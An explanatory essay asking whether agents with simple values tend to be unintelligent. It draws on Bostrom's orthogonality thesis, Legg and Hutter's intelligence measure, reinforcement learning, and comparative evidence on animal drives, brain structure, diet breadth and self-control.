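# Do agents with simple values tend to be unintelligent? Evidence from biology and reinforcement learning

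## What exactly is being claimed?

Philosophers of mind and artificial intelligence (AI) theorists disagree about whether an agent's values and its intelligence depend on each other. An agent is anything that senses its surroundings and acts on them in pursuit of something, such as an animal, a robot or a game-playing program. Some writers hold that agents with few, simple values are usually unintelligent. Others hold that values and intelligence can vary independently, so a brilliant mind could in principle care only about counting grains of sand. The two sides often argue about different claims, because "simple", "intelligent" and especially "usually" each have several meanings.

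The first view looks natural when we compare four agents. A bacterium swims towards sugar and away from some poisons. AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, plays Go to win and can do nothing else. A dog pursues food, water, warmth, play and company, and it can learn commands, find its way home and work out where food is kept. A human pursues all of those as well as friendship, reputation, fairness and amusement, and can learn chemistry. Ranking the four by the number of things they pursue gives much the same order as ranking them by breadth of ability.

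Readers may want to extrapolate from this ranking to more intelligent agents. *Superintelligence 9*, a discussion thread from a 2014 reading group on Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, contains a typical exchange. One participant argued that humans can have goals that a cow cannot conceive of, so a machine far more intelligent than humans should have goals that humans cannot understand. Another replied that intelligence may set an upper limit on the complexity of an agent's goals but sets no lower limit, since a clever agent can understand a cow's goals and could pursue them if its mind worked that way. Both may be right. Comparing the four agents cannot settle the question, partly because they are hand-picked and partly because "pursue" may not mean the same thing for a bacterium as for a human.

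### Goals and rewards

A final goal is something an agent pursues for its own sake, and an instrumental goal is something it pursues only because it helps with a final goal. Much of what people do in a day is instrumental. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) gives the example of filing a tax return, a common goal that nobody would normally attribute to a drive. The distinction matters for the ranking because a more intelligent agent sees more ways to get what it wants, so it takes on more instrumental goals even when its final goals stay the same. If every pursuit is counted equally, intelligent agents will appear to have more goals just because they know more means. The human's long list surely shrinks when instrumental goals are left out, but it is hard to say by how much, since people value friendship and reputation partly for themselves and partly for what they bring.

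A second complication comes from how engineers train artificial agents. AlphaGo learned partly from records of professional games and partly by playing against itself. The self-play is a case of reinforcement learning, or training by trial and error. At each step the agent chooses an action, and the environment responds with an observation and a number called the reward. The training procedure then adjusts the agent so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) illustrates this with a game in which the agent guesses whether two tossed coins will show 0, 1 or 2 heads, and wins a dollar if it is right. With fair coins the best policy is to guess 1 every time, which wins half the rounds. If each coin lands heads nine times in ten, guessing 2 wins 81 percent of rounds (0.9 × 0.9), and an agent that keeps track of its winnings will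 drift towards that guess without being told about the bias. In harder problems the reward may arrive long after the action that earned it, as in Go, where it comes at the end of the game, so the agent has to estimate the total reward to come and not just the next reward.

The rule that produces these numbers is the reward function, which can differ from the agent's final goal. Suppose training on the biased coins yields an agent that always guesses 2. It might pursue dollars, it might pursue correct guesses, or it might just have a habit of answering "2". All three agents earn the same on these coins, and an observer could tell them apart only by changing the game, for example by paying for wrong answers. The goals a trained agent actually pursues are its learned goals, and they can't be determined from the reward function alone.

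A participant in the *Superintelligence 9* thread similarly distinguished the goal that shaped an agent (the training function for a learning program, reproductive fitness for an organism) from the goals the agent itself has. The participant also suggested a rough test for attributing a goal to a system. "This system maximises X" is a fair description if it is much simpler than a full account of the system and adds little error to predictions of its behaviour. A bacterium has goals by this standard, whether or not it wants anything. A system with a long list of unrelated reflexes might fail the test, in which case its values would be neither simple nor complex.

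### Three measures of simplicity

A simple-valued agent is one whose final goals are few and short to describe. This definition uses two measures of simplicity. The number of independent terms is the number of things the agent values separately and for their own sake. Description length is the length of the shortest statement that specifies when the goal is met and how well. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) suggests Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object, as one way to quantify the complexity of a goal. A string of a trillion zeros has low Kolmogorov complexity because a short loop can print it, while a long random string has no such short program. Much of the biological literature relies on a third measure, range, which is the number of different kinds of thing the agent pursues.

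The measures can disagree badly, as four invented final goals show.

| Final goal | Independent terms | Shortest description | Range of things pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win at Go | One | Short (the rules of the game) | Winning positions on one board |
| Produce one particular random string of a million digits | One | About a million digits | A single string |
| Keep warmth, water, sugar and salt each near a set level | Four | Short (four levels and their weights) | Four bodily states |
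| Learn as much as possible | One | Short, if "learn" has a short definition | Nearly anything |

The agent with the random string has simple values by two measures but very complex ones by description length. The curious agent is about as simple as an agent can be in number of terms and description length, yet it has the widest range of the four. A biologist who counts the foods in a species' diet is measuring range, and one who counts drives is measuring terms. An engineer who calls a one-line reward function simple is measuring the description length of that function, which may not be what the agent pursues. Because these researchers measure different things, their results may not necessarily support a single conclusion.

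A weakness of description length is that it depends on the vocabulary. "Make paperclips" is a two-word goal for people who know what a paperclip is. For a system whose only concepts are the positions of atoms, the description of the same goal would be very long, and the system may be unable to represent it at all. Comparisons between agents therefore need a common language. If we describe each agent's goals in its own concepts, the goals of more intelligent agents will tend to look simpler merely because those agents have better concepts.

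Kasirzadeh and Gabriel also offer a scale from 0 to 5 for the goal complexity of AI systems, and a separate scale for generality. They place AlphaGo at 2 for goal complexity and 1 for generality, ChatGPT-3.5 at 3 for both, and a Waymo self-driving car at 4 and 2. The car rates higher than the chatbot on goal complexity but lower on generality, so the two properties don't always rise together. But the goal complexity scale is poorly suited to testing whether agents with simple values tend to be unintelligent, because any link it showed would be partly built in. A system rates higher when it can break a goal into subgoals and balance them, which is a planning skill, and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel start from the premise that more capable agents can handle more complex goals.

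### Measuring general intelligence

General intelligence is the ability to succeed at many different tasks in many different environments, including unfamiliar ones. Legg and Hutter arrived at a similar formula after collecting definitions from psychologists. Intelligence, they concluded, "measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". They then turned the phrase into mathematics:

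Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over all environments μ

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment, which can be any game, puzzle or world that a computer program could describe. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to collect there, on a scale that never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the environment's description length in bits, and each additional bit halves the environment's weight in the sum. There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all count equally. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because they regard a preference for simple explanations as part of intelligence. For example, an intelligent person continues the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a certain fourth-degree polynomial fits the same four numbers and continues with 58.

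Suppose there are only three tasks, with K = 1, 2 and 3, so their weights are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. A specialist that scores 1 on the simplest task and 0 on the other two totals 0.5. A generalist that scores 0.7 on each totals 0.7 × 0.875, or about 0.61, so it wins despite being worse at the specialist's task. Any score above about 0.57 on every task would be enough to win. If the specialist had instead mastered the task with K = 3, its total would be 0.125, and a generalist scoring 0.15 on every task would beat it. Legg and Hutter make the same point with Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer. Chess takes a fairly long program to describe, so it carries little weight, and Deep Blue scores almost nothing on other tasks. They rank it below a simple learner that keeps a table of which action has brought the best reward after each observation and follows the table nine times out of ten.

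The formula has known faults. No computer can calculate K exactly, so Υ defines intelligence but cannot serve as a test of it. K also depends on the programming language in which the descriptions are written, and *Universal Agent Mixtures and the Geometry of Intelligence* (2023) calls the choice of language "highly nontrivial". In the toy case, a language that described the specialist's task in three bits and some other task in one would cut the specialist's score from 0.5 to 0.125. Legg and Hutter concede that the ranking of agents can change in this way, though they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent ones. *Measurements of collective machine intelligence* (2013) objects that the simplest problems get a very high weight. In the toy case, an agent that fails the easiest task but is perfect on the other two scores 0.375, less than the specialist's 0.5. *Realist and Pluralist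 Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) points out that the sum assumes that performances in different environments can be compared, which a pluralist about intelligence would deny.

For the question of simple values, the main difficulty is that Υ does not distinguish an agent that is unable to earn rewards from one that has no interest in them. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into the agent but rejected the idea because it would limit each agent to one goal. They let the environment give out rewards instead, so the agent faces a new goal in every environment. Suppose a very capable agent's only final goal is to count grains of sand. In an environment that rewards solving puzzles, it will solve none unless solving them somehow helps with the counting, so it will score close to zero there, just as it would if it could not solve them. A study that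 found that agents with one fixed goal score low on Υ would therefore be reporting, in part, a consequence of how Υ is defined.

On another reading, the measure favours agents with simple values. Legg and Hutter remark that their agent's goal is also fixed "in a sense", since it always maximises reward, much as a trained dog may learn many tricks but only ever want treats. The agent with the highest possible Υ is AIXI, a theoretical construction that no computer could run, which weighs every environment it might be in and picks the action with the highest expected reward. If reward is AIXI's final goal, then the most intelligent agent possible has simple values, with one term and a description of a few words. The measure counts against simple-valued agents only if reward is a message about what to pursue rather than the final goal itself.

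A fairer test for a fixed-goal agent is to keep the goal and change the surroundings. Legg and Hutter point out that if the rules of chess were changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, while Deep Blue would be useless until its engineers reworked it. The goal is still to win, so Deep Blue would fail because it lacks ability, not because of the scoring rule. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) takes a more drastic approach and measures the computational capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals. Legg and Hutter had considered a similar idea and set it aside because the intelligence of an agent with no goal would be unobservable and have no practical consequences. Varying the surroundings seems better for comparing agents that do have goals. Animal researchers already do something close to this when they give a hungry bird an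 unfamiliar puzzle with food inside.

### Four claims

With these terms in place, "agents with simple values tend to be unintelligent" turns out to cover at least four different claims.

The impossibility claim: an agent cannot be both highly intelligent and simple-valued.

The rarity claim: such agents are possible, but few of the agents that actually exist are of this kind.

The production claim is that intelligent agents with simple values are hard to produce, because training or natural selection for a simple goal tends not to yield high intelligence.

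The ceiling claim: unintelligent agents cannot hold complex goals.

A single example of an intelligent agent with simple values, or a sound proof that one could exist, would refute the impossibility claim. In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Armstrong tries to provide such a proof, arguing that superintelligent agents with essentially arbitrary goals can exist both as idealisations like AIXI and as physically possible machines.

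To test the rarity claim, we have to compare how often agents with simple values are unintelligent with how often agents with complex values are. If the proportions are the same, there is no link. Suppose someone counts 1,000 agents, of which 900 have simple values and 100 have complex ones, and finds that 99 percent of each group are unintelligent. There is no link in this census, even though 891 of the 900 simple-valued agents are unintelligent, and nine of the ten intelligent agents have simple values. Observing that bacteria, insects and game-playing programs are narrow in both their values and their intelligence is therefore not enough to support the claim. The unit of counting matters too, since bacteria so outnumber other organisms that any count of individuals is in effect a count of bacteria.

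The production claim is about causes, and it may hold for some processes but not others. One engineering argument for it appears in *Orthogonality Is Expensive*, a forum post that summarises an essay by the blogger Beren. Many trained systems learn directly from reward which actions to take. They lack the separate parts for knowledge, goals and planning that, the post notes, philosophers tend to imagine in a mind, so one cannot simply swap their goals and keep the rest. A policy that is excellent under one reward function may do very badly under another. Builders accept this because such systems take far less computation to run. The argument gives a reason to expect narrow competence from training on one reward, but how narrow must depend on what earning that reward requires.

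*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) argues that perception, learning and reasoning evolved to help organisms survive, so what an organism learns depends on what it needs. If so, evolved agents are not a random sample of possible minds, but this doesn't imply that they had to have many needs. The essay *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* (2026) grants that very odd minds are possible and disputes only that selection would favour capable minds with "stupid" goals.

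The ceiling claim places no limit on what intelligent agents can value, so someone could accept it and still expect the first superintelligent machine to care only about paperclips. It is easy to confuse with the other three claims because all four imply that simple values and low intelligence will occur together.

### Bostrom's position

Bostrom accepts something close to the ceiling claim and rejects the impossibility claim. His orthogonality thesis holds that an agent with more or less any level of intelligence could, in principle, have more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and reasoning from ends to means. The name comes from picturing intelligence and final goals as perpendicular axes on a graph. The argument is that a search for good plans can serve any goal. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Orthogonality Thesis* adds that if aliens paid people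 for each paperclip, people would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many, so whether an agent holds a goal for its own sake or as a means seems not to affect how well it can plan for it.

The thesis concerns logical possibility. Bostrom says in a footnote that it does not imply that giving a superintelligent agent a chosen goal would be easy in practice. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) claims only that high intelligence does not guarantee any particular final goals. Arbital separates a weak form, on which arbitrarily intelligent agents with any kind of goal can exist, from a strong form, on which pursuing a goal intelligently involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. The weak form contradicts only the impossibility claim. The strong form is closer to the production claim, but it still concerns how hard a goal is to pursue. A training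 process might fail to produce an agent even if there is no special difficulty in such an agent existing.

Bostrom also remarks that it would be easier to create an AI with a simple goal, such as calculating decimals of pi forever, than one with human-like values. If so, engineers who could build very capable systems and chose simple goals because they were easier would produce many intelligent agents with simple values, the reverse of the pattern the four agents suggest. However, this depends on the engineer being able to write the goal into the machine. An engineer who relies on reinforcement learning writes only the reward function and must accept whatever goals the agent learns.

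Bostrom makes an exception for very unintelligent systems. He writes that they might be unable to have very complex motivations, because these would place heavy demands on memory. To "have" a set of motivations, an agent may also need to integrate them with its decisions, which takes processing power. A thermostat with a list of human values attached to it does not have those values, because the list has no effect on what it does. Bostrom treats the exception as a minor qualification, which is fair given his interest in very intelligent machines, but it matters much more for the supposed link between simple values and low intelligence.

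An example shows why. If 400 possible agents were split evenly among the four combinations of low or high intelligence and simple or complex values, the two traits would be uncorrelated. Applying the exception strictly removes the 100 unintelligent agents with complex values. Half of the 200 simple-valued agents are then unintelligent, compared with none of the 100 complex-valued agents. The correlation between simple values and low intelligence becomes 0.5, where 1 is a perfect correlation, even though intelligent agents are still equally likely to have simple or complex values.

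A correlation could also arise even if every box had something in it, as long as evolution or engineering filled some boxes more than others. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, makes the parallel point that superintelligent machines might have very similar motivations even though many different motivations were possible. A strong correlation across animals therefore would not contradict Bostrom's thesis, though it would still need an explanation.

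## Do more intelligent animals have more innate drives?

Richard Ngo has argued that goals become simpler as minds become more intelligent. In an online reply, the commenter rif a. sauros ranked a dog as smarter than a paramecium (a single-celled pond organism) and a human as smarter than a dog, and said that their goals seemed to become more complex in the same order. The commenter extended the ranking to the mathematician Terence Tao, who has the goal of proving theorems whose statements the commenter could not understand.

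Tao is the most informative of the four examples. He and the commenter belong to the same species, so they were presumably born with the same hunger, thirst, fear and need for company. If Tao's goals are more complex, then goals can become more complex without additional innate drives, meaning motivations that an animal has without learning them. The remaining question is whether this also happens between the paramecium and the dog, and between the dog and the human.

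### Bacteria and worms

*Escherichia coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut, is a typical example of an organism that supposedly has one simple goal. It swims by rotating several long filaments. When they all turn anticlockwise, they wind into a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight run of about a second. When one or more reverse, the bundle separates and the cell tumbles on the spot for about a tenth of a second, then sets off in a more or less random direction. The cell compares sugar levels over time because, at about two thousandths of a millimetre long, it is too short to compare the levels at its front and back. Its receptors respond to the current level, while chemical tags on them adjust more slowly and so preserve a trace of the last few seconds. If the current level is higher than the trace, the filaments reverse less often and the run lasts longer.

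Suppose a cell swims back and forth along a straight line at 20 micrometres a second, and its runs last 1.5 seconds towards the sugar and 1 second away from it. Each pair of runs takes it 30 micrometres forward and 20 back, so it drifts towards the sugar at about 4 micrometres a second, although it never picks a direction.

"It seeks sugar" is an observer's incomplete summary of this behavior. *E. coli* steers with five kinds of receptor, which together respond to several sugars, amino acids and short chains of them, and oxygen. It also swims away from some metals and towards a preferred range of temperature and acidity, and other mechanisms keep its internal acidity and salt content within limits. Counting its goals by receptor gives five, but counting them by what the filaments do gives one, because every receptor feeds into a single chemical signal that sets how often the filaments reverse.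 Treating reproductive fitness as the bacterium's goal doesn't help distinguish it from humans, since selection for fitness shaped both.

The roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans* has 302 neurons (males have somewhat more). It crawls towards certain salts and the odours of the bacteria it eats. It prefers less oxygen than ordinary air contains, and temperatures close to the one at which it last fed. It backs away from bitter chemicals, heavy metals, solutions that would dry it out, damaging heat and a touch on the nose. It sleeps, and males will leave food to look for a mate. A hungry worm will cross a repellent barrier to reach a food odour more readily than a well-fed one, so the worm trades off some of these responses against each other.

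A textbook's list of human bodily needs would not be much longer than food, air, warmth, water balance, rest, mating and safety from injury. Some insects the size of a paramecium have similar needs. *Arthropod spatial cognition* describes wasps and beetles with about 10,000 brain cells or fewer that fly, mate and search for hosts.

A dog has drives that a worm lacks, such as attachment, care for its young and play, but it is unclear whether greater intelligence is the reason. Burying beetles feed their begging larvae, and honeybees raise a queen's brood together, though both have far smaller brains than dogs. Octopuses are much better than beetles at solving puzzles, yet most live alone and never raise their young. Whether an animal cares about company or offspring seems to depend at least as much on how it feeds and breeds as on how intelligent it is.

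### Drives that mammals have in common

Mammals allow a fairer comparison, because they differ widely in intelligence but have similar bodies and all feed their young on milk. The neuroscientist Jaak Panksepp argued that they also share the same basic emotional systems. *Mammalian Value Systems* (Sarma and Hay, 2016) summarises the seven systems that he and Lucy Biven listed.

| System | What it leads the animal to do | Brain regions involved |
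|---|---|---|
| Seeking | Explore, and search for what the other systems require | Dopamine pathways around the ventral tegmental area and nucleus accumbens |
| Rage | Attack a specific threat | Parts of the amygdala, hypothalamus and periaqueductal gray |
| Fear | Freeze, then flee | Other parts of the same three regions |
| Lust | Court and mate | Hypothalamus |
| Care | Look after young and others it loves | Hypothalamus and the oxytocin system |
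| Panic/grief | Seek company after separation | Periaqueductal gray, septal area and anterior cingulate |
| Play | Romp with others, alternating dominant and submissive roles | Midline thalamus, though less precisely located |

If Panksepp was right, a mouse, a dog and a human all start life with these seven systems. That would be evidence against a ladder of innate drives, in which more intelligent animals have more of them. However, he was looking for systems that mammals have in common, so he would not have listed a drive found only in the most intelligent species. There is therefore much better evidence that mammals share a core set of drives than that no species has extra ones.

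Sarma and Hay say they leave out the controversies in this field, which are substantial. The psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett denies that categories such as fear and anger correspond to dedicated circuits inherited by all mammals. She thinks people use learned concepts to construct emotions from more basic bodily feelings. Joseph LeDoux, who studied threat responses in rats, accepts that mammals have similar circuits for defending themselves but doubts that activity in those circuits is the same as feeling afraid. Judith Toronchuk and George Ellis would add disgust to Panksepp's list. Panksepp also left out hunger and thirst, which he classed as bodily rather than emotional. It is debatable whether seeking should count as a separate value, since so much of its function is to find what the other systems require.

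Seven is therefore not a reliable count of anyone's final goals. But these disputes do little to support the claim that more intelligent mammals have more innate drives. Barrett's view might imply that humans have more kinds of emotion than rats, but she would attribute the extra ones to learning.

Mammals' drives differ in ways that have little to do with intelligence. Prairie voles form lasting pairs and montane voles generally don't, although the two species are closely related and have similar brains. Part of the difference comes from where their brains have receptors for the hormones oxytocin and vasopressin. Evolution can apparently add or remove an animal's lasting attachment to a mate without much changing its intelligence.

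### The hypothalamus and the cortex

Four of Panksepp's seven systems involve the hypothalamus, a small region at the base of the brain. *Regionalization of the Developing Hypothalamus* calls it one of the oldest structures in the vertebrate brain and says it controls functions including energy balance, temperature, sleep, growth, reproduction and parenting. *Patterns of hypothalamic regionalization in amphibians and reptiles* concludes that the hypothalamus is laid out in mostly the same way in all vertebrates, with subtle differences that may reflect the demands of life on land.

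The similarity is weaker at the level of cells. *A comprehensive spatio-cellular map of the human hypothalamus* sorted human neurons into 413 clusters by the genes active in them, and found no mouse counterpart for 131 of them (32 percent). Some of the mismatch arose because the human and mouse samples covered different areas. But in one group of neurons that both samples covered well, 30 of 91 human clusters had no match. The review *From identity to function* takes this as evidence that the human hypothalamus differs in organisation and function. It is unknown whether any unmatched cluster supports a drive that mice lack. The unmatched clusters could equally adjust when a drive shared with mice switches on, or how strongly.

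The neocortex, the layered outer sheet that handles much of perception, planning and language, varies enormously in size among mammals. In *Dual computational systems in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, Imam, Kielo and colleagues (2026) compared its volume with that of a core of older brain parts in 182 mammal species. On logarithmic axes the slope was 1.40, so a species with ten times as much core has about 25 times as much neocortex (10^1.4). The slope was 0.66 for the olfactory system, in which they included the amygdala, so a species with ten times as much core has less than five times as much of that system. In tarsiers, monkeys and apes, the neocortex takes up 40 to 80 percent of the brain, according to *Primate brain architecture and selection in relation to sex*.

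The human hypothalamus is tiny by comparison. *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* puts its average volume at 0.83 cubic centimetres, less than a thousandth of a 1,300-cubic-centimetre brain. *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease* gives 4 cubic centimetres, but even that would be only about 0.3 percent of the brain.

A large neocortex may not be an adaptation for anything in particular, which is one problem with inferring that intelligence grew while innate drives stayed the same. Finlay and Darlington (1995), in *Linked regularities in the development and evolution of mammalian brains*, studied 131 species of primates, bats and insectivores and found that total brain size predicts the size of each major part very well. The parts whose neurons form last in the embryo grow the most as brains get bigger. They argued that, because the order of formation hardly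 differs between mammals, selection for any one ability would probably enlarge many parts at once. Finlay, Darlington and Nicastro (2001), in *Developmental structure in brain evolution*, later found that for nine of eleven structures, size was more closely related to the size of the other structures than to taxonomic group or body size.

Volume is also a poor guide to the number of drives. The classic measurements, by Heinz Stephan and colleagues, do not isolate the hypothalamus. *Understanding the Evolution of Mammalian Brain Structures* describes an extended version that covers 376 species but divides the brain into only 12 structures, and the hypothalamus is included in a larger one, the diencephalon. Where researchers have measured the hypothalamus directly, its size can vary greatly with an animal's way of life. *An Adult Brain Atlas Reveals Broad Neuroanatomical Changes* reports that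 the hypothalamus is between 85 and 263 percent larger in three populations of Mexican cavefish than in surface fish of the same species. The cavefish sleep, feed and respond to stress differently, but surface fish also do all three.

The brain data are thus consistent with a stable set of drives in mammals but fall well short of proving it.

### Mammalian values plus cognition and culture

Sarma and Hay apply the idea of a common core to human values, which they suggest can be informally split into mammalian values, human cognition, and several thousand years of social and cultural evolution. They want a starting guess for a machine that would learn human values by watching people, and they suspect this guess could be much simpler than you would expect from the complexity of human society.

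Sarma and Hay borrow an example from negotiation theory. Two friends are choosing a restaurant, and one asks for Indian food while the other asks for Italian. If the first really wants something spicy and the second really wants noodles, a Thai restaurant will please both. Similarly, Sarma and Hay think many apparent conflicts between human values may be conflicts between different ways of serving the same underlying values.

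The proposal's division between emotions below the cortex and cognition within it is probably too neat. Imam and colleagues reject the popular story in which a logical neocortex grew over an emotional "lizard brain", because all vertebrates have essentially the same segments from forebrain to spinal cord. Even in Panksepp's list, grief involves the anterior cingulate, which is part of the cortex. But Sarma and Hay's main idea requires only that mammals have similar drives, wherever in the brain these are located. They suggest testing this by inferring goals from videos of humans and of other mammals, then seeing how far the two sets of goals agree.

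The restaurant example raises a more serious difficulty. Chilli causes a burning pain, and babies don't like it. People who love spicy food have learned to, and they usually eat it for its own sake, so it has become a final goal. Learning can therefore add final goals to the mammalian drives, not just instrumental ones, and a species that learns more may end up with more final goals.

### Instincts and behavioural repertoires

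Some evidence seems to suggest that more intelligent animals have more innate drives. In *The Principles of Psychology* (1890), the American psychologist William James argued that humans have a greater variety of instinctive impulses than any other animal, contrary to the common view that animals live by instinct and humans by reason. He thought we fail to notice these impulses because they often block one another, and because once we have acted on an impulse, memory lets us foresee its results. For example, the behaviour of someone who is both curious about a stranger and afraid of him can look like deliberation.

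James may well have been right that reason and instinct are not rivals. His comparison between species is much weaker, because he listed human instincts at length without giving similar lists for other animals. He also defined an instinct as a way of acting that achieves some end without foresight or training. His list of more than thirty therefore has separate entries for sucking, biting and chewing, which all serve hunger, alongside items such as curiosity and parental love that look more like final goals. The length of such a list also depends heavily on who writes it. In 1908 William McDougall listed about a dozen instincts for humans, and Panksepp and Biven listed seven.

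The neurobiologist Mark Changizi made a more systematic comparison in 2003. He collected ethograms, catalogues of everything observers have seen a species do, from the ethology literature of the mid-twentieth century. He reports in *Neuroscientist's Embarrassment* (2010) that mammals with larger brains for their body size had more behaviours in their ethograms, but that absolute brain size showed no such relationship.

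The usual measure of relative brain size is the encephalisation quotient, the ratio of an animal's brain mass to the brain mass expected for its body size. A standard formula predicts a brain of about 190 grams for a 65-kilogram mammal. A human brain weighs about 1,350 grams, so a human of that weight has a quotient of about 7. An elephant's brain is more than three times as heavy as a human's, but the elephant's quotient is only between 1 and 2. Changizi regards relative size as the better correlate of intelligence, but notes that this is disputed for primates. Deaner and colleagues (2007) found that absolute brain size predicted the cognitive performance of non-human primates better than the quotient did. If absolute size is the better guide, Changizi's result no longer shows that more intelligent mammals do more things.

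The pattern also fails to hold outside mammals. *Are bigger brains better?* (Chittka and Niven, 2009) points out that many insects have highly varied repertoires despite very small brains, with more than 50 distinct behaviours described in the honeybee. *Brain size predicts learning abilities in bees* notes that large mammals have brains about a million times bigger than an insect's but repertoires that are not much larger. In octopuses, squid and their relatives, *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods* found no sign that species with bigger brains have more ways of foraging or defending themselves, although many of the records were incomplete.

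Even a perfect correlation between braininess and number of behaviours would be weak evidence about drives, because several behaviours can serve one drive and one behaviour can serve several. A squirrel gathers, buries, digs up and cracks nuts in order to eat, while a dog may run from fear, to catch a rabbit or for fun. Suppose two species each have five drives, but one has four behaviours for each drive and the other has twelve. Their ethograms (lists of observed behaviours) would contain 20 and 60 entries, and anyone who treated these as goals would think the second species had three times as many. Ethograms also get longer when observers watch for more hours or split one behaviour into two. Changizi's finding fits the view that brainier mammals have more ways to pursue the same goals at least as well as it fits the view that they have more goals.

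### More drives, or more goals built on them?

More intelligent mammals probably do not have many more innate drives than less intelligent ones, but they do seem to have many more goals that depend on learning and planning. Chimpanzees in a laboratory will learn to work for tokens that they can exchange for food. Humans work for money, and also study for years to qualify for the work. Some of these goals then outlast their original purpose, which the psychologist Gordon Allport called functional autonomy. A student who takes up mathematics to please a teacher may still be proving theorems long after forgetting the teacher. Learned goals like these easily explain Tao's rung on the ladder, and may also explain most of the distance between the dog and the human.

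This explanation suggests that intelligence leads to complex goals, but someone who expects simple-valued agents to be unintelligent needs a reason to think that having few goals limits intelligence. Counting mammals' drives can't provide that reason, because the drives vary too little between species. No mammal cares only about food, or only about mates, so we can't compare the intelligence of such an animal with a dog's. Species do vary widely in how many ways they can satisfy the same drive. Koalas and rats both get hungry, but koalas eat almost nothing except eucalyptus leaves, while rats eat nearly anything.

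## Do species with narrower diets and habitats have less general intelligence?

Field biologists routinely record what animals eat and where they live, so they can compare the breadth of a koala's diet with that of a rat's. They have no comparable records of any species' final goals. Breadth of diet and habitat is therefore the nearest measurable stand-in for breadth of goals, although it captures only range, one of the three measures of simplicity.

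Diet breadth is an imperfect stand-in for the simplicity of an animal's values because different foods can take very different skills to obtain. Koalas can easily find eucalyptus leaves all year. The main difficulty is that the leaves are tough, poor in nutrients and mildly poisonous, and the koala's gut and liver mostly take care of that. A rat's food turns up in different places, runs out and is sometimes poisoned bait. Rats nibble a little of an unfamiliar food and avoid it afterwards if they fall ill, and they prefer foods they have smelled on other rats' breath. If rats are better than koalas at learning in general, this could be because they eat many foods or because each of those foods is harder to get. A species could also need great skill to obtain a narrow diet, or almost none to obtain a broad one.

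Researchers also disagree on how to decide which species are specialists. Devictor, Clavel and colleagues (2010), in *Defining and measuring ecological specialization*, warn that the many competing definitions have obscured the concept. *Diverging selection on body size in specialist terrestrial mammals* (2026) counts a mammal as a specialist if it eats only one type of food, which makes about a third of land mammals specialists. By that rule, a monkey that ate only leaves, but from eighty kinds of tree, would be a specialist, although a biologist who counted plant species would call it a generalist.

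### Correcting for shared ancestry

Suppose a biologist compares five species of leaf-eating monkeys with five omnivorous species and finds that all five omnivores have larger brains. If the leaf-eaters inherited both their diet and their small brains from one ancestor, and the omnivores inherited theirs from another, the two traits may have changed together only once, so the association could easily be a coincidence even though it holds across ten species.

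Most comparative studies handle this problem with phylogenetic generalised least squares (PGLS). An ordinary regression fits the line that best predicts brain size from diet, and assumes that the errors for different species are unrelated. PGLS assumes that close relatives have similar errors, because they share much of their evolutionary history. For example, if a family tree is 10 million years deep and two species separated 2 million years ago, they share 8 of the 10 million years, so the expected correlation between their errors is 0.8. The expected correlation is zero for two species that separated at the root of the tree.

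Researchers then estimate a number called λ, usually between 0 and 1, from the data and multiply these correlations by it. If λ is 0.5, the correlation for the closely related pair falls from 0.8 to 0.4. If λ is 0, PGLS becomes an ordinary regression. When λ is close to 1, five very close relatives count for little more than one observation.

The correction keeps researchers from counting one evolutionary change more than once, but it cannot show whether diet or intelligence changed first, or whether a third trait affected both.

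### Self-control in 36 species

The best evidence that broad diets go with intelligence comes from *The Evolution of Self-Control* (MacLean, Hare and colleagues, 2014). The team gave the same two problems to 567 animals from 36 species of mammals and birds, 23 of them primates, whereas earlier researchers had mostly compared brains or collected anecdotes. Both problems measured self-control, which the team defined as the ability to hold back a tempting but counterproductive action.

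Twenty-seven species took the A-not-B task. An animal found food in container A three times in a row, then watched the experimenter put food in A and move it to container B. To succeed, it had to search B instead of returning to A. Thirty-two species took the cylinder task, in which an animal learned to take food from an opaque tube by reaching in through the open end. The experimenter then switched to a transparent tube for ten trials. Animals that reached straight for the visible food hit the tube's wall.

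Species that did well on the cylinder task tended to do well on the A-not-B task, with a correlation of 0.53 among the 23 species that took both. MacLean and colleagues averaged the two scores for these species. Absolute brain volume best predicted both cylinder scores and average scores, explaining between 43 and 60 percent of the variation. Brain volume adjusted for body size explained only 3 percent of the variation in average scores. The Asian elephant had the largest brain but the lowest A-not-B score, and brain volume predicted scores on that task well only when the researchers left the elephant out.

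The team tested the effect of diet only among primates, which had the best ecological records. They measured dietary breadth as the number of food categories that observers had reported a species eating. Primates with broader diets had much better self-control. The percentage of fruit in the diet, group size, and the size of the area a species ranges over did not predict scores. Dietary breadth and brain volume together explained about four fifths of the variation in primates' average scores, and breadth made the larger independent contribution.

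This correlation is strong, but it comes from only about 15 primate species with scores on both tasks. The direction of causation is also unclear. Broad diets may favour self-control, or animals with more self-control may discover more foods. MacLean and colleagues also consider whether broad diets simply make it easier to feed a large brain, but dietary breadth still predicted scores after they accounted for brain volume.

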